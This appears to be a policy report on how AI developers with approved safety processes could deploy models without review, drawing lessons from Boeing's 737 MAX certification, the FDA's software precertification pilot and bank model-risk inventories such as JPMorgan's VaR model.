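# Detecting AI models that skip safety review inside developers with approved safety processes

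## How a model can escape review inside an approved firm

A safety review of an artificial intelligence model assesses the harm the model could do and the safeguards meant to prevent that harm, before people start to rely on the model. To get such reviews done, a regulator can examine each model itself, or it can study how a developer tests models and makes decisions, approve that process, and leave the individual models to the firm. Supervising the developer means fewer decisions for the regulator, which matters when firms change their products every few weeks. But a firm can be in good standing while some of its models go into use without anyone having reviewed them.

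### Models, versions, variants and deployments

A model is a very large set of numbers and the software that runs them. Training adjusts the numbers, called weights, until the model turns inputs such as a question into useful outputs such as an answer. A version is one fixed state of a model that the developer has saved and labelled, usually with a number or a date. A variant is a model that the developer makes from another by training it further, changing its settings, letting it use more computation per answer or removing its safeguards. One expensive training run can lead to dozens of variants, including a small, fast one for phones, one for programmers, and one that refuses no request and that only a few employees may use.

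A developer can deploy a model externally, to customers or the public, or internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only inside the organisation that built it, where it already does real work. For example, engineers who let an unreleased model write their company's software have deployed it internally. California's main law on advanced AI, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party. A developer can therefore run a model inside the company for a year without deploying it under that definition.

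### Reviewing a model and approving a process

Model-level review is a documented safety assessment of one identified model or version before a stated use, ending in a decision about that model. Firm-level approval is a regulator's or certifier's acceptance of a developer's safety process as a whole, in place of a decision on each model. The regulator reads the firm's safety framework, which contains its written rules for assessing models and acting on each result, and may also check that competent people apply it. The regulator then knows how the firm usually assesses models, but cannot tell from the framework whether the firm followed it for a particular release.

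Most AI laws require a developer to have a safety process, but no official approves it. California requires a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as one in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies may then verify the companies' claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks California's law provides for almost no verification. It objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

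Other American rules follow the same pattern but add requirements. New York will keep a list of developers, who must register through a state portal by 1 January 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois will require independent outside auditors to check compliance every year from 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Of these measures, the Illinois audit comes closest to an outside judgment on a firm's process, but it is a report on compliance, not a licence. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that federal safeguards are voluntary and the mandatory bills have not passed.

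California may go further. In November 2026 a state agency recommended that the state itself set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Governor has already signed another measure, SB 813. A California Assembly committee analysis, written before the bill passed, describes standards for auditors who assess AI systems and models, which differ from approval of a developer.

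The term "approved firm" is literal in some industries, such as aviation, but mostly an analogy for AI developers. Outsiders take an AI developer to be in good standing when it has the framework the law requires and no authority has found fault with it.

### Six routes past a review

An unreviewed model, in the strict sense, is a model in use that nobody reviewed even though the applicable rules or the firm's own process required a review. Using a model without a review is not a breach if none was required. Several of the routes below remove the requirement on paper, so that the firm can say, sometimes correctly, that it did not have to review the model.

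**The model is classed as not new, or not "frontier".** California, New York and Illinois all tie their duties to frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Training computation only roughly indicates what a model can do. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, almost certainly fell short of 10^26 but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that the law should cover developers and not models.

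What counts as a new model is also flexible. In its non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission counts everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's life, including distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). The developer of a model in the EU's highest risk class must still assess it continuously, so the rule gives no exemption, but there is no "new model" to prompt an outsider to look.

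When a different company modifies a model, the Commission's rough test for whether the result is a new model is whether the changes used a third of the original computation. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), reports seeing further training on small data sets quickly change what a model could do, with far less computation than that. California's rule is tighter on this point because it counts the operations in the original run and all later training, so a lightly retrained frontier model is still a frontier model. However, the developer must publish a new report only if the new version is "substantially modified", and the developer's own framework describes how it decides that.

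**A firm can treat a more capable model as a mode of one it has already reviewed.** Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that many current models do reliably better on many tasks when they have more time to work on a question. A firm could review a model at its ordinary setting and months later sell a "deep" setting that uses fifty times the computation per answer, without a new name or review. The EU's code of practice, a set of commitments that developers may sign, partly prevents this. Kwon and Casper explain that signatories must update their report on a model when its capabilities change materially, and that the code names more computation per answer as one trigger, though the signatory judges which changes are material.

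**The firm uses the model only internally.** The research department can spend months using a version that complies with any request, without a customer ever seeing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats it as an open question whether the EU's AI Act covers such use. California's and New York's laws do cover internal use, but they only require a firm's framework to provide for a review when the firm decides to use a model "extensively", and neither law defines the word.

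**The firm releases the model as a limited test.** California's definition of deployment excludes giving a model to a third party if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This exclusion is reasonable because outside testers need the model before anyone can report on their tests. But a firm might give a preview to 200 business customers "for feedback", and half of them might build it into their daily operations by the end of the month. At some point evaluation would stop being the main purpose, but there would be no release date to mark the change.

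**The developer replaces a model but keeps its name.** Most customers use a model over a network, where they request it by name and see only its answers. For example, a company could replace a model called Atlas with a cheaper one without changing the name, the price or the published safety report.

**The model changes gradually after its review.** Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a firm assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools through February. By March the system may be substantially more capable, but the firm has had nothing to disclose if it judged each change immaterial under its own criteria. A single assessed system can also split into several that each change separately.

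A model can escape review by more than one of these routes in turn. A developer may give selected customers a preview of an internal variant that has gradually changed over several months, then replace the model they were paying for with that variant without telling them.

### No review, an unpublished review, and the wrong review

A missing system card (the public report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, also called a model card) shows only that the firm didn't publish one. The firm may have skipped the review, or it may have finished a complete assessment a week before release and published nothing about it. In the second case, a large developer in California would have done the safety work but broken a duty to publish, because it must publicly summarise its risk assessments before or when it deploys a new frontier model. If the firm never released the model externally, there may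 be no breach, because the public reports cover external deployment, while summaries of internal risk go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

A review against the wrong standard is harder to spot than a missing one, because the paperwork exists and may even be public. The firm may have put the model in too low a risk class and run the shorter list of tests, applied last year's framework, or tested the version with safeguards and then used the version without them. Kwon and Casper stress that an internal system can carry quite different risks from the public product built on the same underlying model, so a clean result for the product is little evidence about the internal system. Strictly, the internal system has had no review, so this case overlaps with skipping review altogether. The EU code also lets signatories define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable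 risk, so an outsider will often be holding a firm to rules the firm wrote.

Each case requires different evidence. One dated internal report is enough to show that a review took place and stayed private. To show that a firm used the wrong standard, an investigator must compare the assessment with the framework in force at the time and check which version the testers had. Proving that no review happened is hardest, because the investigator must either search the places where a review would be recorded and find nothing, or find an employee who will testify that there was none.

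### Forty variants in a year

Much depends on what the law requires developers to file. For example, a hypothetical firm makes 40 variants in one year: 6 separately named new models, 10 modified releases of existing models, and 24 for internal use only. The regulator might use firm-level registration, which requires the firm to register itself regardless of which models it has, or product-level registration, which requires it to register each model or service. We assume for now that the firm files everything the rule requires.

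| What the firm must file | Variants the regulator learns of | Variants it does not learn of |
|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | 0 | 40 |
| New products | 6 | 34 |
| New and modified products | 16 | 24 |
| New and modified products, plus each model in internal use | 40 | 0 |

Firm-level registration gives the regulator only a contact at the firm. Even the duty to register modified products leaves out 60% of what the firm made.

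The bottom row is optimistic about internal use because it assumes that firms list each model. California instead requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Four summaries a year could cover all 24 internal variants without distinguishing them. Worse, a firm has nothing to summarise for a model that nobody assessed. Under a rule worded like that, the regulator could learn of as few as 16 variants or as many as 40.

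The middle rows depend on the firm's own labels. Suppose 2 of the 6 new models fall below the computing threshold, and the firm judges 4 of the 10 modifications too small to count. Even if the firm never lies, a regulator that registers only new products now hears of 4 variants, and one that also registers modified products hears of 10.

A regulator can also know that a variant exists without knowing whether anyone reviewed it. Suppose that 3 of the 40, one modified release and two internal variants, skipped a review they should have had. A regulator that registers only new products would have none of the three on its list. One that also registers modified products might have one, and with full internal reporting it might have all three. But a team that skips the review may well skip the filing too, particularly if both start from the same launch checklist. If that happened with all three,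 the regulator would receive 37 filings, each with a proper review attached, and nothing in them would show that any were missing.

More filing by the same people does not fix this. The regulator or an auditor would have to start from the firm's model inventory (its list of all its models, with the owner, use, version and review status of each) and run a completeness test, which checks the inventory for omissions against records that other people compiled. Computing bills are one such record, because the three missing variants used computing time.

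## Approving the firm instead of the product: Boeing and the FDA's software pilot

American aviation comes much closer than AI to real firm-level approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but the law lets it leave much of the checking to manufacturers it has approved. Boeing held such an approval when it developed the 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A year before the 737 MAX was certified, Boeing had made part of its flight-control software more powerful. The FAA officials who agreed to leave that software out of the pilots' manual did not know about the change.

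The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered going further. From 2017 to 2022, it ran a pilot to test whether it could appraise companies that make medical software and then review their products less, or in some cases not at all.

### How the FAA delegates certification

Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to do checks on the FAA's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail how this worked on the 737 MAX. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after obtaining about 600,000 pages of records and interviewing two dozen people.

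Boeing divides an aircraft's certification into plans and proposes which ones its own unit should handle, and the FAA decides which to delegate. The unit's members, called authorised representatives, remain Boeing employees while they inspect and test the design to check whether it meets the rules. The FAA should then review their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, before it issues a type certificate, which approves the design. So the FAA still decides on each product, but it relies heavily on the firm's findings.

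The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk designs and keep anything novel or critical to safety. But during the 737 MAX programme, the share of certification tasks it delegated rose sharply. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General, whose figures the committee quotes, found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 tasks (about a third) in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016, four months before certification. High shares are normal in the industry. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

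These counts give every task equal weight, so they don't show whether the 12 tasks that the FAA still held in November 2016 covered everything dangerous. By the time of certification, the FAA had delegated the approval of two safety analyses that covered the software at the centre of both crashes.

### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight-control computer. If a sensor on the fuselage measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

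The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight from Jakarta and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa.

In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said that no rule required it to do so.

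Boeing also had a commercial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the previous 737 train in a simulator before flying the new one. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount would have totalled between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. They warned in their minutes that stressing a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative also agreed to the approach.

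The committee accepts that the description was technically accurate and that some of the papers Boeing gave the FAA called MCAS new. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a separate inquiry that the committee cites, concluded that Boeing should have presented MCAS as novel. The label mattered because novelty was one of the FAA's reasons for doing review work itself instead of delegating it. An AI developer gains the same advantage when it classes a capable new model as an update to an old one.

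At about 8 a.m. on 30 March 2016, the heads of the 737 MAX programme approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds and gave it more power to move the stabiliser. Boeing needed the change to meet the FAA's requirements on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. At 11:16 the same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the officials responsible learned of it only after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about the redesign when he sent the email.

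Boeing's chief project engineer, Michael Teal, also did not fully understand what he had approved that morning. He told the committee he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. After the redesign, Boeing did not re-evaluate the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed.

Two safety analyses might still have brought the change to the FAA's attention. The FAA had originally kept the approval of both for itself, but it delegated them to Boeing in the last four months before certification. It had decided in April 2015 to keep the first, on the stabiliser. Boeing submitted a revised version in November 2016, and in December the FAA accepted it and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a revision of the second, on the flight-control computer, because some of the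 information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

### Who noticed, and why the FAA did not hear

Boeing's engineers noticed the weakness before the FAA did. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, colleagues discussed what would happen if a sensor gave faulty readings, and one answered that MCAS would shut down immediately, which it did not do in either crash. The representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not take them to the FAA.

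The representatives were supposed to act for the regulator, but the people who could reward or punish them worked for Boeing. This made them more likely to stay silent. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure has strong evidence of what happened, because much of it is Boeing's own emails, minutes and test records. Its evidence of motive is weaker, and the committee finds it hard to know whether Boeing meant to deceive or simply judged badly. The committee also concedes that some of the representatives' failures to pass on information broke no FAA rule. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If it did, a regulator checking only whether Boeing had followed the approved process might have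 found nothing wrong.

Another fault on the same aircraft did depart from the approved design, which included an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing's software made the alert depend on an optional display, so it failed to work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, and an authorised representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work, without telling the FAA or the airlines. The FAA's acting head later said that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every 737 MAX. The nearest AI equivalent would be a developer that reviews one version of a model and then serves another.

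The FAA also kept its approval of Boeing in place despite signs that the company was struggling to follow rules. By 2015 the FAA was conducting 13 enforcement investigations of Boeing. It settled them in an agreement that took effect in January 2016. Boeing paid $12 million and risked having to pay another $24 million if it did not meet the terms. One term barred the top two people in the delegated unit from advocating for Boeing. Ten months later, the FAA had delegated almost nine-tenths of the work on the 737 MAX to that unit.

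### What changed after the crashes

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires makers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that moves critical flight controls or changes the flight path without the pilots' command, and how that system can fail. They must also disclose any later discovery or design change that would materially alter what they have submitted. This rule would have required Boeing to report the March 2016 redesign, although the manufacturer still makes the first judgment about whether a change is material.

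Boeing still holds delegated powers, with some limits. In 2019 the FAA stopped letting it issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. Each finished aircraft needs its own certificate before delivery, which covers that aircraft and not the shared design. In September 2025 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA had already renewed Boeing's broader authorisation for three years from June 2025.

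### The case for delegation

Few people think the FAA could check everything itself. Its staff is limited, and a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than any outsider. Aviation authorities around the world delegate some of this work for these reasons, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

The safety record is good too. American airlines had one passenger fatality from 2010 to 2018, while operating 10.5 to 11 million flights a year. Manufacturers did much of the certification work during that period, so most of it was probably sound. However, the record is only indirect evidence. Well-trained pilots and careful maintenance can prevent a flawed design from causing accidents for years. The figure also covers only American airlines, so it would exclude both 737 MAX crashes even if it covered more years.

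Direct review by the regulator can also fail. After batteries caught fire on Boeing's 787 in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire. The FAA had reviewed that assessment and missed the omission. The committee also describes FAA managers overruling their own specialists, in Boeing's favour, about lightning protection on the 787. Taking work back from a firm helps only if the regulator's own reviewers are competent and their managers listen to them.

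Delegation can work if the regulator learns when a low-risk item has become a high-risk one. The FAA's original division of labour was reasonable for MCAS as Boeing first described it, but the agency had no dependable way to learn that MCAS had changed. The Inspector General had warned in 2012 that some FAA offices were failing to track or deal with delegated staff who performed poorly.

### Could a good company skip product review?

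MCAS went unnoticed in a product that the FAA still had to certify. The FDA's pilot was more radical because it tested whether the regulator could drop some product reviews for companies it trusted.

That would be a large departure for the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call its usual method approval regulation, in which the regulator requires a firm to test a product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. In drug regulation, they write, the regulated unit is the molecule even more than the firm. A good reputation may speed up a company's next application, but the company still has to file one. The method also works only if the regulator can see that a product exists and that somebody has tested it. For drugs this is fairly easy, partly because insurers pay only for listed products.

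Medical software strains this arrangement because companies can update it after release, sometimes urgently to close a security hole. FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) argues that the 1976 device law is poorly suited to such rapid changes. The agency launched its pilot in July 2017 and enrolled only nine companies, because federal law requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more parties.

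The plan had four steps. The FDA would appraise the company, then decide whether a given product needed any review before sale. If it did, the review would be shorter than usual. Once the product was on sale, the company would monitor how it performed. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* identifies the second step as a separate "review determination", in which a precertified company might have avoided product review entirely.

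### What the FDA looked for in a company

The FDA called its assessments excellence appraisals and organised them around five qualities:

- **Product quality:** whether the company measures defects and reduces those that affect safety.
- **Patient safety:** how it manages risks and protects patients' data.
- **Clinical responsibility:** what part its clinical staff play.
- **Cybersecurity responsibility:** how it finds threats, reports them and counters them.
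- **Proactive culture:** whether its quality programmes go beyond basic training in procedures.

Appraisers spoke to engineers, clinicians, customer-service workers and other staff, either on site or remotely. They asked for evidence that each company followed its written procedures. More mature companies could also show that they measured the results, and the most mature could give an example of a measurement that had led them to improve a product.

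The FDA collected more than 250 overlapping indicators that companies used for this purpose and sorted them into nine categories, including complaints, defects, releases and rollbacks (returns to an earlier version). One indicator, defect density, is the number of confirmed defects per thousand lines of code. A program of 40,000 lines with 12 confirmed defects would score 0.3. That figure may help show whether a company writes software carefully, but not whether a particular app misses a dangerous heart rhythm.

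These appraisals never became a proper scoring system. The FDA did not want to fix the design too early, so it ran the first ones without set criteria. The findings were therefore too general to support regulatory decisions. The agency concluded that any permanent scheme would need to define in advance what appraisers evaluate. Companies also used different words and formulas for similar measurements, which made comparison harder.

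In the appraisals, the FDA learned more from indicators showing that processes worked over time than from reading the procedures alone. This matters for any regulator that accepts a safety process on paper.

Some of the indicators could also help find products that skipped review. Companies counted their releases, urgent releases and failed deployments from event logs. The FDA wanted these counts as signs of how well a company ran its process, but an inspector could use the same logs to match each release to a review and ask about any that had none.

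One outside commentator told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the FDA wanted a manufacturing-quality rule "on steroids". He thought the agency hoped to learn things about quality that product testing cannot reveal, and to be sure that companies had a culture of quality. An appraisal of a company can do this and still be a poor substitute for testing its product, because the two measure different things.

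### How the pilot compared the two routes

A product application repeats a lot of information about how the company develops software. The FDA hoped to check this information once for each company and reuse it for every product. The product review could then be shorter and focus on what was specific to the product, such as whether it worked for patients.

The FDA tested the idea in two ways. First, its staff went back to applications the agency had already reviewed and tried replacing some of the software documents with a summary of the company's appraisal. A bare statement that the company was precertified could work if reviewers were not expected to check the basis for it. A full report could also work if reviewers could study it in depth. Medium-length summaries worked worst because they raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

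Second, the FDA took new applications from volunteer companies and built a "mock" package for each from the company's appraisal and the shortened review. It compared each package with the ordinary review through De Novo, its route for new kinds of device that carry low or moderate risk. The mock packages had no effect on the FDA's decisions, so no product reached patients on the basis of a company's appraisal.

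The design was sensible but yielded little data. Few products qualified because the pilot included only nine companies and one type of application, and the FDA concluded that De Novo applications were not the best way to test the scheme. Its final report gives no tally of how often the two routes would have led to the same decision. Monitoring after release was also unfinished. In 2020 the FDA was still calling for more testing to understand how health benefits might appear in data from everyday use.

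The FDA found that company appraisals could not replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these reviews were particularly valuable for novel or higher-risk devices. Even for low-risk devices, it wanted further development before it could say which could safely rely on an appraisal alone. The agency tested few products, so its judgment reflects what it had learned so far, and a better-designed trial might support more reliance on appraisals.

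### Why existing law got in the way

The De Novo route caused one of the legal problems. When the FDA classifies a new kind of device through De Novo, it can set special controls that apply to every later device that is substantially equivalent, whoever makes it. If the FDA had written the pilot's terms into those controls, companies that had never joined the pilot or undergone an appraisal would have had to meet them. The agency could therefore test its scheme on only a few products, and could not confine the legal effects to those products.

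The FDA also had no power to demand company-level information that the law did not already require. The nine companies volunteered a lot of information, but their records differed, which made it hard to develop a consistent method. Under a permanent scheme, the FDA would need to get such information from reluctant companies too, and to keep getting it after a favourable appraisal.

In September 2022 the FDA ended the pilot and concluded that the scheme was not practical under its existing powers. It said a new approach would need legislation, which could add a company-based route alongside the established forms of product review.

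## Bank supervision and the search for undeclared models

A large bank can use hundreds of statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what a complicated security is worth and how much the bank could lose on a bad day. Supervisors in the United States and Britain approve some of these models individually, mainly those used to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. For the rest, they rely on each bank to find its models, list them in an inventory and have competent people check them. The FDA only ran a pilot of its company-based route, but bank supervisors have relied on banks' own reviews for years. Those reviews can only cover models the bank knows it has, so supervisors have had to pay attention to the inventory too.

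### The American guidance of 2011 and its replacement

For 15 years the main American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017. The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 and withdrew several related documents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists them, including the 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and the OCC's handbook booklet on model risk.

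According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the replacement guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It still covers simpler machine-learning models. A bank that uses a chatbot must work out for itself what controls it needs. In April 2026 the agencies said they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI.

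The British equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect on 17 May 2024. The authority's *PS6/23* (2023) limited the principles to firms with permission to use their own models for capital calculations. Technical officers at the Bank confirmed that the principles apply to all models, according to an article for the trade body UK Finance. This suggests that the permission determines which banks are covered, and that those banks must apply the principles to every model they have, not just those used for capital calculations.

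### What counts as a model

The 2011 guidance defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. That could include a formula in one analyst's spreadsheet. The British definition is similar but also allows qualitative outputs. The consultancy Forvis Mazars, in *Model risk management*, calls it "quite broad" and recommends counting as a model any quantitative method that produces a final output on a bank's regulatory, financial or pricing risk.

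The American agencies have since narrowed their definition of a model. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* requires a model to be "complex". It excludes simple arithmetic, such as that found in spreadsheets, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The consultancy KPMG tells banks that this allows "aggressive inventory de-scoping", which means taking things off the list of models.

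A good argument for doing so is that a bank has few people who can test a model properly, and validating hundreds of trivial spreadsheets wastes their time. But a spreadsheet can become important after it leaves the list, much as MCAS became more powerful after Boeing and the FAA had agreed how to treat it. The guidance also doesn't define "complex", so the bank decides what counts as complex.

The new guidance handles minor models better than it handles minor calculations. If a bank judges a model immaterial because it affects few decisions, the bank may do little more than identify it, monitor it and watch for conditions that would make it material. The bank still knows the model exists. When the aim is to find undeclared models, letting a firm review some models lightly is much safer than letting it leave them off the list.

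### What the inventory records and who validates a model

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to keep an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired. For each model, they were supposed to record its purpose, inputs, outputs, restrictions, last update, the people responsible, and the dates of completed and planned validations. If a variation of a model needed its own validation, the bank was supposed to list it separately and cross-reference it to the model's other variations. An AI developer that followed the same rule could not treat the review of an old variant as covering a new one, unless it decided that the new one needed no separate validation.

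The 2026 guidance describes a model inventory as common industry practice and calls for enough information to understand the models' risks, individually and together. It mentions models under development or in use, but not retired ones. Britain's supervisor expects a comprehensive inventory that also helps a bank identify how its models depend on one another, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. If one model supplies numbers to five others, a mistake in it can affect all six.

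Validation means testing whether a model works as intended and finding its limits. Validators examine the model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor it in use. The 2011 guidance called for them to have some independence from the people who built and used the model. The consultancy Management Solutions notes that under the 2026 version, validation is judged by its rigour, not by how the bank organises its risk department. The 2026 version still calls for critics who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed.

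Banks generally validate a model before first using it, but the 2026 guidance lets them use one before validation is finished if there is an urgent business need and they consider controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The inventory needs to show these exceptions, or an examiner cannot distinguish them from unreviewed models.

### Checking for models that are not on the list

The 2011 guidance called for internal auditors to compare records of model use with records of validation, and to assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete. The 2026 guidance is vaguer, saying that internal audit, where it plays a part, should generally evaluate whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether staff follow the policies. It no longer mentions a completeness test, although an auditor could reasonably include one, and neither version explains how to test for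 completeness.

An examiner who only samples from a bank's model inventory will never find a model that is missing from it. The examiner can instead start with a number the bank relies on, such as a loss estimate in a board report, find out what calculated it, and check whether that model is in the inventory. An examiner could do the same with a sample of loan decisions, or use supplier invoices to look for models the bank has bought.

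Asking each department head to sign a statement that the list is complete would be cheaper. It might uncover models that people had forgotten to declare, but a manager who doesn't realise that a spreadsheet is a model will sign in good faith.

There appear to be no published figures on how often banks or examiners find models missing from inventories. Supervisors keep most examination findings confidential, so they may know more than they publish. Bank supervision offers AI regulators a method with a long history but no public measure of how well it finds undeclared models. Inventory size is little help either, because a bank whose list shrinks by a fifth after the 2026 changes may have removed trivial calculations or lost track of important ones.

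### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

A bank can also declare a model, have it validated and still get a badly wrong answer. In early 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The bank measured the portfolio's risk partly by value at risk (VaR), which it defined as the most it expected to lose on 95 out of 100 trading days.

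In January the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over a separate limit for four days. At the end of the month it adopted a new VaR model, which cut the reported figure by about half. The breach was one reason for the change, but staff also thought the old model overstated the risk, and new international capital rules required an update anyway.

On 13 April the bank reported that the office's VaR, calculated with the new model, had averaged $67 million in the first quarter, about 30% below the $95 million limit. On 10 May, after going back to the old model, it restated the average for the same trades as $129 million, about 36% above the limit.

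JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was separate from the traders, had approved the new model. In a 129-page report published in January 2013, the bank found that the man who built the model had never developed a VaR model before. He also reported to a trader, who emailed him on 23 January to keep up the pressure on the validators. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the report as saying that the model ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy and paste data from one to the next. The validators knew this and made automation a condition of approval, but nobody checked whether it had happened. They also asked for only limited back-testing, which compares a model's past estimates with actual results.

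The worst mistake was in the formula for measuring how much a default rate had moved. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the mistake halved every movement calculated this way and made the market look calmer than it was. For example, if a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the formula would give a move of about 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The bank could not establish exactly how much this lowered the VaR, partly because it did not know whether the mistake affected every instrument.

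More back-testing might have caught the problem. If a 95% VaR is right, losses should exceed it on about 3 days out of 60. If the true VaR is twice the reported one and daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the reported figure on about 12 days out of 60. Real trading results are messier, but a validator should notice a difference that large within a few months.

The bank looked again because it was losing money. By mid-April the portfolio had lost more than $1 billion. On 10 May JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of the second quarter, according to an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. In its quarterly report, filed the same day, the bank said that its disclosure controls were effective. The final loss was more than $6.2 billion.

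In early May a member of the Model Review Group examined the pricing software that supplied the VaR model and found that it was not running the calculation the group had approved. The difference had little effect on the VaR, but it led the reviewer to look more closely at the rest of the model and find the other errors. An auditor checking an inventory could have found the VaR model listed as approved without learning that part of it differed from what the validators had approved.

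JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) concluded that the Chief Investment Office had shown poor judgment in the first quarter and had been poor at raising problems with senior managers. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also criticised the OCC in its March 2013 report. The bank had told the OCC in January 2012 about the breached limit and about a new model that would sharply reduce the investment office's VaR, but the examiners had not followed up.

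### What would and would not work for AI developers

A broad definition of "model" would probably work well. Unlike the computing thresholds in American state laws, a bank-style definition depends on what a model does. An AI developer could list every model that does real work for staff or customers, whatever its size or name, and then decide how much review each one needs. American bank supervisors have moved away from a definition that broad, and the list would be long, but adding an entry takes far less work than a safety review.

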